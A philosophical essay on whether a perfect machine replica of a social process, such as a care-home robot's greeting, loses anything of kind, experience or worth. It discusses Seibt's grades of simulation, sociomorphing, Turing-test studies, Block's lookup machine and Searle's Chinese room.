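# Is anything lost when a social process is perfectly replicated by a machine?

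## What the question asks

A social process is a sequence of behaviour between agents that counts as something social, such as a greeting, a promise or an act of comfort. Engineers now build machines that take part in these processes. Philosophers who study the machines disagree about whether a machine that did everything involved in a greeting would have greeted anyone, and how much it would matter if it had not.

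Suppose a robot stands in the entrance hall of a care home. When a resident comes down to breakfast, it turns its head towards her, waits until she is near enough to hear, and says "good morning" with her name. She answers and goes in to breakfast a little more cheerful. When she comes back a minute later for her glasses, the robot does not repeat the greeting. The exchange went well by any test that she or a bystander could apply. The question is whether anything could still be missing. Possibly nothing is, but perhaps the robot was not glad to see her, or did not know what a morning is.

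A social robot is designed so that people will treat it as a partner in social interaction. Cynthia Breazeal, the roboticist who built the expressive robot head Kismet, wrote in 2002 that people should interact with such a machine "as if it were a person, and ultimately as a friend". AI systems without bodies have since partly achieved that aim. *Behaviourism's Revenge* links their skill at complex verbal behaviour to a rapid spread of relationships between people and AI, some of them deep and emotionally intimate. The difficulty is that people can treat a machine as if it were a person whether or not it is one.

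### The soft problem and the hard problem

Even describing the scene in the hall is awkward. Saying that the robot recognised or greeted the resident looks false, because in the ordinary sense both words require a mind. Yet "a loudspeaker played a sound at 8.04" leaves out everything she responded to. In the Goethe-Institut interview *Learning How to Live With Robots*, Johanna Seibt, a philosopher at Aarhus University in Denmark, says that human social cognition pushes people towards descriptions that are "both wrong and yet not entirely wrong". People speak just as loosely when they say that dogs greet their owners. Seibt thinks the metaphor is plain there, because a dog never says how nice it is that you have finally come home, but a robot can be made to say this.

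Seibt calls this the "soft problem in the ontology of social robotics", ontology being the part of philosophy that sorts what exists into kinds. Her chapter in Hakli and Seibt's *Sociality and Normativity for Robots* (2017) sets the task of describing what happens between people and robots when "our concepts for human social interactions as such are inapplicable". They don't apply because social interaction, as traditionally understood, requires both partners to have consciousness, intentions and a grasp of norms, and here only the person has them.

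Seibt rejects the view that the encounter is a game of pretend, in which the resident plays at being greeted as a child plays at riding a stick. She distinguishes words that describe a thing's features from words that commit the speaker to something, and puts "person" in the second group. Calling something a person means committing to treat it in certain ways, and someone who only pretends to make a commitment has not made it. So nobody can treat a robot as a person in a merely fictional way. The argument is stronger for persons and promises than for a hello in a hallway, which commits nobody to much, but it does show that pretense cannot explain all of social life with robots.

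Seibt's glossary entry *Robophilosophy* replaces the idea of pretence with simulation, meaning a similarity between two processes. A robot greeter acts like a human greeter in ways a researcher can list. Sociality then becomes a matter of degree, and Seibt distinguishes full realization, where the process itself takes place, from five ways of simulating it.

Suppose somebody finishes this job for the robot in the hall and describes every part of its greeting. The timing is real social timing, the turn of the head does what a human's does, and the pleasure in the voice exists only as sound. Even if everyone agreed on this description, the resident's daughter could still ask whether her mother is getting less than she would from a nurse, because the description identifies differences without establishing whether any of them is a loss.

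The daughter's question also remains as the differences shrink. If the robot had an inner state that arose when pleasure would and did whatever pleasure does, every part of the greeting would have a working counterpart in the machine. She could still ask whether the counterparts were as good as the originals.

That is the hard problem, or at least a reconstruction of it. In a conference abstract from 2014, printed in Aarhus University's *Ontology of Simulation*, Seibt promised some reflections on what she calls, by analogy with a term of the philosopher David Chalmers, the "hard problem" of the philosophy of social robotics. The abstract supplies the name without a formulation. The formulation adopted here is this: does a perfect functional replica of a social or intentional process leave out anything that matters? (An intentional process is one that is about something, as a wish or a belief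 is.)

Redefining "social" would not settle the question. In the Goethe-Institut interview, Seibt asked whether to take the quotation marks off the word and apply it to anything that behaves in the right patterns, or to keep its traditional sense. Either might be a sensible decision about vocabulary. But if everyone adopted the looser sense tonight, the robot's greeting to the resident would count as fully social tomorrow without having changed at all, and the daughter would still be worried, because her worry was not about the word.

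The answer to the hard problem might be that nothing is lost. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and cognitive scientist at Lehigh University whose abstract appears alongside Seibt's, raised the possibility that sufficiently simulated sociality is genuine sociality. If so, the daughter has no need to worry. Bickhard does not accept that this is true of present robots, and whether it is true of any robot depends on what kind of process a greeting is.

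The hard problem of robot ontology differs from Chalmers's hard problem of consciousness. Chalmers asks why physical or functional processes come with experience at all. For example, he asks why there is something it is like to smell coffee, when the smelling could apparently go on without any experience. He wants to explain something people undoubtedly have. The hard problem of robot ontology is about whether a copy loses anything important, and experience is only one of the things it might lose.

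Solving either problem would leave much of the other unsolved. If a theory of consciousness showed that the robot in the hall feels glad, the daughter might still want to know who is responsible when it promises to wake her mother and fails to. If the theory showed that the robot feels nothing, the greeting might still have lost little, since neighbours often say good morning with hardly any feeling on either side.

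In Racciatti's *Conversation with Johanna Seibt* (2017), Seibt observes that philosophers of AI have concentrated on the machine's capacities, whereas social robotics focuses on the interaction, which can be "more or less asymmetrically conscious, intelligent, or emotionally involved". Bielefeld University's *How social should AI be?* (2024), which announces a later lecture by Seibt, adds that individual actions can be functionally similar while what people do together still depends on how they do it with one another. Because a greeting involves two parties, replicating the greeter may not be enough to replicate the greeting, and something could be missing between them that inspecting either one would not reveal.

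### Mousetraps and wedding rings

A thing's functional role consists of what triggers it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other things. A mousetrap's role is to catch mice, and nobody doubts that a device that does this reliably is a mousetrap, whether it uses a spring and a bar, a sheet of glue, or a bucket with a tipping lid. Mousetraps are therefore an example of multiple realizability, which means that very different materials and mechanisms can fill the same role.

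Functionalism applies the same thought to the mind. On this view, pain is whatever state is typically caused by damage to the body, makes whoever has it wince and want it to stop, and sends them to the cupboard if they believe there is aspirin in it. Any state that plays that role is pain, whether it occurs in neurons or in something else. Hilary Putnam, who did most to launch the view in the 1960s, used the example of the octopus, whose nervous system is very unlike a human one. It would be strange to conclude for that reason alone that an octopus can't feel pain.

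Multiple realizability does not by itself prove functionalism. Someone can believe that many kinds of brain, and perhaps some kinds of chip, can produce pain, and also believe that playing pain's functional role is not sufficient for it. And even if a mental state is nothing more than its role, it does not follow that the same is true of a social process. Part of what makes something a promise, for example, may lie outside both parties' heads, in rules and in what other people will enforce.

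People care about more than the role a thing plays. A jeweller can make a second wedding ring of the same gold and weight, down to the scratches, and it will do whatever the first one did. Most people who had lost the first ring would say they had still lost something, and they would not be mistaken about what rings do. Much of the argument over replicas is about whether a given social process is more like the mousetrap or the ring. The answer need not be the same for a hello as for a declaration of love.

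### What "perfect" means

People who call a replica perfect can have very different things in mind.

Behavioural replication means producing the same outward responses to the same inputs, by whatever inner means. Breazeal sought only this for Kismet: "Believability is the goal. Realism is not necessary." Here, a perfect replica would respond as the original would to every possible input, including inputs that never occur. A robot with forty recorded greetings for forty residents may work well on ordinary days, but it fails this standard because it has no suitable response to a resident who comes downstairs in tears.

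Even a complete match in behaviour does not show what happens inside the machine. Schubert, in *Tackling the Pretty Hard Problem*, imagines "sensory mimics", humanlike machines some of whose senses receive only symbolic statements. Where a person sees a red cup, such a machine might receive only the information that there is a cup and that it is red. Schubert thinks engineers are close to being able to build these machines, and uses them to argue that interacting with people and the world as humans do is no reason to attribute humanlike consciousness to a machine. A functionalist can agree, since a mimic's inner workings differ from those of someone who sees. The example counts against judging by behaviour alone, but it does not apply to a machine that also copies the inner workings.

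Functional replication copies the inner causal organisation of a process as well as its outward results, possibly in another material. A perfect functional replica has a counterpart for every inner state that affects the process, with the same causes and effects. Which states must be copied depends on how finely the process is described. Described only as devices that catch mice, a spring trap and a glue trap are functionally the same, but they differ once the description includes the catch, the spring and the bar. A coarse description of a greeting might mention only noticing an arrival and speaking, while a finer one would include the memory of yesterday's quarrel that delays the "good morning" by half a second. So "perfect functional replica" has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the level of detail. A fair amount of disagreement about robots is probably about which level to use,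 since people who feel that something is missing can demand a finer description and people who want to declare the job done can choose a coarser one.

Physical duplication reproduces a thing part for part in the same material, and a perfect duplicate is physically identical to the original inside its boundary. It also has the same behaviour and inner organisation, because the same parts in the same surroundings work in the same way. It can still differ in ways that lie outside that boundary, such as its origin. A banknote copied atom for atom in a cellar is a forgery because of where it came from, even if no instrument could tell it from the real one.

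The question is hardest to answer for functional replication. A copy that matches only behaviour might lack everything inside the original, so it is too easy to say what could be lost. A physical duplicate has the same material as the original, so a difference in material can't explain any loss. This makes it a good test of whether history or setting matters.

### Kind, experience and worth

"Is anything lost?" also combines three separate questions. The question of kind is whether the replica is a case of the same process, such as a real greeting or a real promise. The question of experience is whether the replica involves the experience that the original does. Experience here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, that there is something it is like to go through the process. The question of worth is whether the replica is worth the same to those who take part in it or depend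 on it.

Even between people, a greeting can take place without gladness. A hotel receptionist who says "good morning" to the two-hundredth guest of the day while thinking about lunch has still greeted the guest, but without the gladness that a warmer greeting would carry. Whether anything of worth is lost depends on the guest. One who only wanted to know that the desk was open has lost nothing, while one who has spoken to nobody for three days may feel the difference. The feeling can also occur without a greeting, as when a man is delighted to see his neighbour across the street but says nothing.

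For robots, the question of kind has had the most attention. Bisconti Lucidi and Carnevale describe a split between scholars who hold that people and social robots cannot have social interactions at all and scholars who allow an asymmetric sociality, in which the partners bring unequal capacities. Seibt, who belongs to the second group, argues in *Depiction as possible phase in the dynamics of sociomorphing* (2023) that robots already realize some basic kinds of social coordination and merely simulate more demanding ones, such as coordination through empathy. She also remarks that people may experience the smiles of Ameca and Sophia, two humanoid robots with mobile faces, as insincere. Anyone who reacts this way has accepted the robot's smile as the right kind of thing, since an insincere smile is still a smile, but thinks the feeling that should go with it is missing and will quite likely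 value it less.

These questions need separate arguments, though they are easy to confuse. If the robot feels nothing, it takes a further argument to show that it did not really greet her, and another to show that the greeting was worthless. In Aarhus University's *Robophilosophy* (2014), the organisers of the first Robo-Philosophy conference, including Seibt, similarly separated the questions of whether machines can simulate a given human capacity, which concepts should apply to the result, and whether people should want social robots at all.

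Each of the eight cases below ends with answers on kind, experience and worth. Where the arguments do not settle one of these, it is listed as open.

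## A robot returns a greeting: sorting kinds of simulation

Some people say good morning to their car, which does nothing in return. A NAO, a humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall, can return a greeting, and it can also wave first to prompt one. Seibt draws this contrast in her chapter in Hakli and Seibt. The robot's behaviour therefore needs its own description alongside the person's.

Suppose the robot in the care home's hall is a NAO. The resident says "good morning", and it turns its head towards her, waves, and says "good morning" back. Seibt divides a greeting into parts and asks how well the robot does each one. In her lecture at Bielefeld University, the parts of an ordinary greeting are noticing each other, a smile answered by raised eyebrows, and a pair of hellos. For the NAO, a better division is noticing the other person, making the gesture (the wave and the words), and meaning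 it.

The list includes meaning the greeting because, unless one takes a purely behavioural view of social life, a definition of greeting has to cover what the greeter intends and understands as well as the outward behaviour. The behavioural requirement is easy to meet, since people see a smile wherever something like a mouth turns up at the corners, even on a mouse, a sponge or a car. Seibt suggests that this tendency evolved because mistaking a thing for a social partner does little harm, while failing to recognise a real one gives offence.

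### Six ways to do part of a greeting

The similarity that Seibt calls simulation may extend to every working part of a process or only to a few, and her formal definitions grade it in five steps. Stated informally, and more roughly than she states them, the six modes, counting full realization, are:

- Full realization: the process itself takes place. On Seibt's view, a robot that keeps a polite distance from the people it passes in a corridor really does coordinate its movements with theirs.
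- Functional replication: every working part of the process has a counterpart, though the two processes differ in other ways. A future NAO would functionally replicate noticing the resident if it went through all the working steps of human recognition in circuits instead of neurons.
- Imitating: the main steps resemble those of the original, but the match is not complete. A NAO that raises its upper arm, bends its elbow and swings its forearm from side to side imitates a human wave.
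- Mimicking: the result resembles the original result but comes about in another way. Kismet mimics a spoken "hello" with a voice synthesiser.
- Displaying: the robot shows outward signs of a process that it does not carry through. Kismet displays recognition when it looks towards a visitor, because it recognises rather little.
- Approximating: the robot produces a crude version of some of the outward signs, as Kismet does when it smiles.

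Seibt assigns Kismet's three grades for the sake of argument in the Bielefeld lecture. She grades Sophia higher than Kismet on recognition but lower on voice. Both robots say hello, but they fall short of a human greeting in different ways. An engineer could use the grades to decide which part to improve, or to ask whether there is any ethical reason to aim higher than mimicking.

### 216 greeters

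Any of the six modes can go with any of the three parts, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles that a greeter could have. Seibt calls the table that lists them a simulatory expansion. Four of its lines might look like this:

| Greeter | Noticing | Gesture | Meaning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive neighbour | full realization | full realization | full realization |
| Neighbour who waves while reading his phone | displaying | full realization | displaying |
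| NAO in the hall | mimicking | imitating | displaying |
| Perfect functional replica | functional replication | functional replication | functional replication |

Some of these grades are debatable. The NAO's noticing would be downgraded to displaying if the robot turned out to say good morning to anything about as tall as a person. The neighbour with the phone is included because people simulate greetings too.

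A greeting has two parties, and each can have any of the 216 profiles, which makes 216 × 216 = 46,656 possible pairings. In 216 of them, both parties have the same profile. The other 46,440 are asymmetric, meaning that the parties do at least one part of the greeting differently. On the traditional view that both partners need the full set of capacities, only one pairing counts as social, and the resident's exchange with the NAO is no more social than her exchange with a vending machine. Seibt's table classifies the exchange with the NAO separately, as one in which the person realizes all three parts and the robot simulates them to various degrees.

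The abstract of Seibt's chapter gives the size of the full expansion as (6n × n) × (6n × n), where n is the number of parts. This cannot be right as printed, because 6n counts the options across all the parts, not the ways to combine them. The n in 6n is almost certainly an exponent that lost its superscript in typesetting, so the expression should read (6ⁿ × n) × (6ⁿ × n). With three parts, that gives each party 216 lines of three columns, instead of 18 lines. *Reconfiguring RD&D processes* (Vestergaard, Damholdt and Seibt 2022) describes the table in a way that fits this reading, since two robot models that simulate the same action differently appear on different lines.

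The table grows exponentially with the number of parts. If the words count as a fourth part, separate from the wave, there are 1,296 profiles and about 1.7 million pairings, too many to fill in by hand. Seibt suggests looking for patterns in the table instead. For example, merely displaying one part might force a robot to mimic another, or some kinds of simulation might succeed mainly in short encounters or in ones that involve touch.

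### Levels and points of view

Seibt and her colleagues later built the table into a larger framework called OASIS, the Ontology of Asymmetric Social Interactions. One addition is a scale of ten levels of social coordination. The scale runs from biological mechanisms that work without anyone's attention, such as the way people spread out in a lift, to teamwork in which the partners plan together, recognise each other as partners and think of themselves as "we". A single greeting can draw on several levels. According to Vestergaard and colleagues, a robot may realize the preconscious coordination in a greeting while only simulating the intentional speech.

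Sociality varies with the level of coordination an act requires and with how well a robot simulates the act. In 2022, Vestergaard and colleagues thought that robots did worse the higher the level. Seibt remarked in the Bielefeld lecture that this no longer quite holds. Conversation is an obvious exception, since it belongs near the top of the scale and language models do it far better than most robots shake hands.

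How well a robot simulates an act may also affect what people take the act to be. The psychologist Herbert Clark and the linguist Kerstin Fischer propose that people experience social robots as depictions of social agents, somewhat as they experience a puppet. Seibt accepts this for the ceremonial bow of Asimo, Honda's humanoid robot, because it simulates a bow so poorly that people see it as a depiction of one. But when Asimo points to the right, she argues, people understand it as really pointing, which seems correct at least for those who use the gesture to find their way.

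The other addition concerns points of view. When the resident greets a neighbour, she understands her own act in the first person ("I am saying good morning"). She also has some idea of how the neighbour will take it (the second-person perspective) and how it would look to anyone who knows the local customs (the third-person perspective). The neighbour has the same three perspectives on his own act. An actual onlooker adds a seventh, and may see something neither of them has in mind. Vestergaard and colleagues give the example of a passer-by who watches two people shake hands and sees them breaking the COVID rules.

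Of the seven perspectives, Vestergaard and colleagues assign the robot's three to the roboticist, who is not in the hall but has translated them into the NAO's design. Whoever programmed the wave had to anticipate how a resident would take it, perhaps two years earlier and in another country. This is a sensible way to describe a present-day NAO, but it is less obviously right for a perfect functional replica, which would use inner states of its own to anticipate the resident's reaction. Assigning even those states to the engineer would mean assuming that the robot has no point of view.

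### What the resident perceives

The usual explanation for why people greet robots is that they anthropomorphize them, but the word has no settled meaning. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) cites a review by Damholdt and colleagues that found seven definitions in 57 studies published between 2000 and 2020. Seibt and her colleagues use the word for projecting imaginary human capacities onto something that lacks them, and they think this often misdescribes what people do with robots. They propose the term sociomorphing for perceiving real social capacities that are not human ones, as people do with animals. Someone who undresses in front of a dog without embarrassment still treats it as company, but as a kind of company that doesn't judge nakedness.

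Vestergaard and colleagues arrived at the idea through a puzzle in their data. They used one questionnaire to measure which capacities people attribute to robots and another to measure how readily people anthropomorphize animals and artefacts. They also observed people with a robot. Some participants whose answers showed little tendency to anthropomorphize still went through the routines of a social encounter. Their behaviour alone would have suggested that they anthropomorphized the robot, contrary to their answers. The researchers concluded instead that these participants were working out how to deal with a new sort of partner. One of them wondered in an interview, "Is this how I should greet a robot?"

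This is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out the old explanation. Questionnaires record considered opinions, and a person can sincerely deny that robots have feelings and still react for a moment as though this one did. The participant who asked how to greet a robot also wondered whether it would think about it if nobody greeted it, which sounds a lot like anthropomorphizing. People probably do both, sometimes within the same sentence. Vestergaard and colleagues hypothesize that what people think a robot is capable of is linked to how its company feels to them, and they leave this for further experiments to test.

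The distinction matters for the question of loss because it affects whether the resident is under an illusion. The NAO really does detect that somebody has arrived and direct its greeting at her. She is not mistaken if she responds to that, but she is if she responds to its apparent pleasure at seeing her.

Bisconti and Possati, in *Sociomorphing and an Actor-Network approach to Social Robotics*, object that OASIS remains centred on humans because it allows for non-human sociality but then grades robots by how closely they resemble people. They also think that studying one person with one robot hides much of what a robot does in a place like a care home, where residents may discuss it with each other or cuddle it together. They would rather trace how the robot changes the whole network of relationships. Their criticism is fair if the aim is to discover new forms of sociality. It has less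 force when the scale is used to ask whether a replica loses anything, because the replica then has to be compared with a human greeting. Still, a resident might gain a neighbour to talk to about the robot, and the table would not include that.

Zebrowski and McGraw (2022), in *Carving Up Participation*, keep the concept of sociomorphing but drop the grades of simulation. They want to use it in research on artificial general intelligence, where the goal is a machine that thinks, not just one that behaves sociably. They combine it with participatory sense-making, a theory according to which an interaction can take on a pattern that neither party intended, as when two people meet in a corridor and keep stepping to the same side. They cite an experiment by Reed and colleagues in which people moved a handle to bring a mark onto a target, either alone or with the handle linked to another person's.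 The pairs were faster, even though the partners pushed against each other and many thought the other person was getting in the way.

If greetings work like that, pairing two separate sets of grades could miss part of them. Seibt's general definition of an interaction leaves out how its parts relate in time, so a NAO that waves back ten seconds late can have the same profile as one that waves back at once. She lets researchers add timing when they define a particular type of interaction, and they would have to do so for greetings. Neither adding timing nor dropping the grades would establish whether the robot means its greeting. Zebrowski and McGraw acknowledge that their own approach leaves open whether two systems could look the same to everyone who deals with them yet differ in what they are.

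### Where to put the perfect robot

The last line of the table above describes the perfect functional replica, which has a functional counterpart even for meaning the greeting. Seibt's list puts functional replication one step below full realization, and by definition the difference between them can't be functional.

Some non-functional differences are trivial. A robot made of plastic can still be a greeter, just as a trap made of glue can still be a mousetrap. Other differences may matter more. Perhaps the neighbour feels glad, while the robot's counterpart of gladness comes without any feeling. The difference between the top two modes affects whether the robot greets only if some non-functional property, such as this feeling, is part of what greeting is.

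A strict functionalist denies that there is any such property. The replica is in a state with the right causes and effects, so it means its greeting. The top two modes are then the same, which leaves five. The table shrinks to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 profiles, and the number of pairings falls from 46,656 to 15,625. The functionalist would reclassify the other 31,031 pairings, about two thirds of the total, because each includes at least one functional replication. Someone who was a functionalist about noticing and gesturing but not about meaning the greeting would count 150 profiles.

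Seibt acknowledges in a note to her chapter that she relies on an intuitive understanding of "functional" and "non-functional", and that defining them precisely would be quite complicated. It would be especially hard for anyone who thinks that all properties are in some sense functional, even qualia (the felt qualities of experience). In another note, she allows that someone could coherently claim that future robots will imitate or functionally replicate intending to do something. She does not say whether a robot that functionally replicated an intention would have one.

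That policy is reasonable for a classification that people with different theories of mind are supposed to share. Researchers can draw up the table without taking a side, and can use it with little trouble for Kismet or a NAO, which are far from the disputed step. But to classify the perfect robot correctly, they must first decide whether its functional equivalent of meaning a greeting counts as actually meaning it, which is at least a large part of the hard problem.

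Seibt counts robots like the corridor robot at the top of the list as realizing this kind of coordination, although the definitions might seem to make them functional replicas at best. The corridor robot has wheels, and it presumably feels none of the discomfort that makes a person step back when a stranger stands too close. Seibt is probably right, because keeping a polite distance seems to consist in what one does. But agreeing with her means being a functionalist about corridor manners, and it is easy to make that decision without noticing. The definitions of the modes do not help us decide whether to be functionalists about "good morning" too.

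Sociomorphing has the same problem. Seibt and her colleagues define it as perceiving features that are actually there. When the resident sees the perfect replica as glad, she perceives correctly if its working equivalent of gladness is a kind of gladness. Otherwise, she projects a feeling onto it. We can't tell which she is doing without knowing what the robot has.

One possible solution is to emphasize a qualification in Seibt's definition of functional replication, that a system replicates a process as some other system would realize it. The perfect robot might therefore replicate the human way of greeting while also fully realizing greeting in its own way, much as someone who uses sign language greets as fully as someone who speaks. A functionalist could accept both descriptions, but neither would answer the daughter's question.

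The sorting therefore locates the hard problem fairly exactly, between the top two modes in the column for meaning it, but doesn't solve it. For the NAO in the hall, the answer on kind is mixed, because the robot manages some of the coordination that a greeting involves but doesn't mean the greeting. For the perfect replica, the answer depends on what "meaning it" covers. It can't cover being glad, or the bored hotel receptionist would hardly ever greet anyone. If it covers only intending the words as a greeting and knowing what greetings are for, a functional account looks promising, because people normally identify an intention by what it leads someone to do. But that account isn't established, so the question of kind stays open. The question of experience is open too, since we can't learn anything about feeling by grading the parts of a greeting until we have decided whether feeling is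 functional.

A higher grade does not always make a greeting worth more. A crude wave makes no difference to a resident who cannot see, but a robot that only displays noticing may greet a coat stand instead of a person. Seibt and her colleagues do not use the table to judge worth either. Vestergaard and colleagues address worth with a rule they call the Non-Replacement Maxim, which says that social robots may only do what humans should do but cannot. How much the perfect replica's greeting would be worth to the resident remains open. But if a nurse on duty has time to say good morning, the rule would give the resident's daughter a case against the replica, whatever its grades.

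## A simulated storm, a running program and a conversation

A computer can simulate a rainstorm down to the individual drops without making anything wet. But if one computer imitates another so closely that it goes through every step of a spreadsheet program, it is running that program, and the totals it calculates are real totals.

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) compared a computer simulation of understanding to a simulated storm to argue that it understands nothing. Bickhard was thinking of a running program when he suggested that simulated sociality might be the real thing. Deciding which comparison fits would help to place the perfect robot in Seibt's table. If meaning a greeting is like a storm, the copy may lack it altogether, but if it is like a program, the copy has it.

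Conversation is a better test case than a wave because it seems to need a good deal of understanding and because machines have come closest to matching people at it.

### Passing for a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game played in writing. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a version in which an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then says which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figures sometimes quoted as a pass mark, 70% after five minutes, come from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000.

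Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, each lasting up to five minutes, with 284 participants. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Interrogators picked it over the real person as the human in 185 of its 254 games, or 73%. When the researchers left out the persona and told GPT-4.5 only to convince the interrogator that it was human, the figure fell to 36%. To check that interrogators could recognise a weak imitation, the researchers also included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picks out key words and builds stock replies around them, and interrogators picked it as the human in 23% of its games.

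So the interrogators were not just guessing, but in nearly a quarter of ELIZA's games they still picked it as the human over a real person. One of them rejected the human witness with the reason "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile".

The five-minute games were short, with a median of eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Segersven and Henttonen (2026) set no time limit in *Cultural Competence in Context*, and their games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. They ran the test in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, which wrote its own role instructions after reading a description of the experiment. They expected the model to fail because Finnish is scarce in training data and its everyday form differs a lot from the written language. The judges' final answers were right in 17 of the 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. Judges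 who treated colloquial language as a sign of humanity did especially badly.

The study covered only 36 games, so the judges may have had some ability that it was too small to detect. On the researchers' scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average was 0.03, but the spread of the scores gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.36. The top of that range would mean roughly two right answers for every wrong one. Speech also seems harder to fake than text, which matters for a care-home robot because it has to talk aloud. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who judged spoken dialogues classified them correctly about 73% of the time.

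Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. Segersven and Henttonen treat it as a measure of whether a system can pass as a member of a particular social world, which usually takes a person years of participation. They think people who dismiss this as surface mimicry underestimate the competence it requires. They are probably right, but more than one kind of inner process could produce that competence, including one that involves no understanding.

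### Every conversation on tape

Suppose a very large team of programmers writes down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks are all sensible. To keep that side consistent, they give it the replies that somebody's Aunt Bertha would give. They put the whole collection on tape. When a judge types a sentence, a simple machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types a fourth.

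In conversation, this machine would be a perfect behavioural replica. Yet it has "the intelligence of a toaster", as the philosopher Ned Block put it in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it on the tape. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who would seem a genius to anyone watching only one board.

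Nobody could build the full machine. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. If intelligence were simply the capacity to respond sensibly, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be impossible even in principle, but this one involves no contradiction.

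*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, the machine is not a perfect behavioural replica. Block had considered one possible difference in behaviour, that the tape must run out whereas a person seems able to go on talking. He answered that people also stop eventually, because they die. That seems a fair answer for any test that a person could finish.

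The example counts only against behavioural replication. The machine has nothing inside it that works like remembering an earlier remark or wanting to change the subject, so it isn't a functional replica of Aunt Bertha. Block has doubts about functionalism, and he also doubts that a robot would think if it merely worked out a person's next move from a description of that person's psychology. But in a note he says that he would count some symbol-manipulating systems as intelligent, and that others don't qualify because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among ours.

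The calculation also shows that GPT-4.5 can't contain a table like Block's, because no computer could hold one, so it must produce its replies in some way that needs less storage. That isn't enough to show understanding. Block suggested that a small table combined with ELIZA's tricks might do as well as an ordinary person who gets bored and stops listening. That worry is reasonable for an exchange of eight messages with someone making small talk, but much less plausible for an hour and a half of conversation in Finnish.

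### The man with the rule book

Searle's argument is more ambitious than Block's because it applies to a machine running any program. His immediate target was a program by the computer scientist Roger Schank, which answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Schank's program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Some researchers said that such a program literally understood the story.

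Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room and given a batch of Chinese writing. He then gets a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first by shape. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what shapes to hand back. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and some questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers. Eventually he follows the rules so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

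He still has no idea that the story involves a hamburger. But he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so if running the program were enough to understand Chinese, he would understand it. Searle concludes that it isn't enough, because the program deals only with the shapes of symbols (syntax), while understanding requires knowing what they mean (semantics).

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines that do, and he says it is an empirical question whether something with a different chemistry could think too. He objects to confusing simulation with duplication. A computer can simulate a process with only the right inputs and outputs and a program that gets from one to the other, but duplicating the process requires the causal powers that produce its effect. Nobody expects a simulation of lactation to produce milk, and Searle thinks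 understanding depends on the biology of the brain much as lactation depends on the biology of the body.

The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the baskets of symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that if the man doesn't understand it, nothing that is merely a part of him could.

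That last step doesn't follow. A theatre may contain an actor who speaks Danish, although the theatre doesn't speak anything. Similarly, a man might contain a process that understands Chinese without understanding it himself. This would be strange, but so would memorising enough rules to keep up with native speakers. Searle adds that the Chinese part of the man knows only that one squiggle follows another, whereas the English part knows about hamburgers, but this assumes that the Chinese part doesn't understand, which is the point in dispute.

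Searle has a stronger case when he accuses his opponents of begging the question. They infer that the system understands because it gives the right answers, but Block's machine gives the right answers too. The systems reply therefore shows that the man's ignorance doesn't prove that nothing in the room understands, but it gives no reason to think that something does.

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and movable limbs, which connect its symbols to things in the world. Searle responds by imagining himself in the computer's place. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. His response has the same weakness as his answer to the systems reply, since the man's failure to understand doesn't show that the robot as a whole fails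 to understand.

However, part of Searle's answer still holds, because anyone who thinks the camera and limbs make a difference has conceded that symbol manipulation alone is not enough. A functionalist can readily accept this, since a symbol's connections to the world are part of its functional role. If the robot in the hall produces a symbol only when one particular resident comes downstairs, and the symbol makes it turn towards her and say her name, that symbol is much more plausibly about her than a mark on paper in a locked room would be.

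Searle also considers a program that simulates every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He replaces the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He says it is absurd to think that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese, because they copy only the formal pattern of the brain's activity and not its causal powers. But water does push through the pipes, and one valve does affect another. Chalmers disagrees with Searle mainly about whether that sort of causation is enough for understanding.

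### What survives a change of parts

A program is an abstract object, like a recipe, but a computer running one is a physical thing in which voltages change other voltages. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) argues that Searle's point about syntax applies only to the program. The running machine has causes and effects inside it, as a brain does, so it might have meanings too.

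Chalmers needs to explain when a physical system really runs a given program. His answer is that the system's causal structure must mirror the program's formal structure. The simplest programs consist of rules of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), where S is the present inner state, I is the input, S′ is the next state and O′ is the output. Two such rules would cover a little of what the robot in the hall does:

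- (not yet greeted, resident arrives) → (greeted, "good morning")
- (greeted, resident arrives) → (greeted, silence)

The second rule is why the robot doesn't greet her again when she comes back for her glasses. A machine runs this program only if it would follow each rule whenever it applied, even if she never forgets her glasses.

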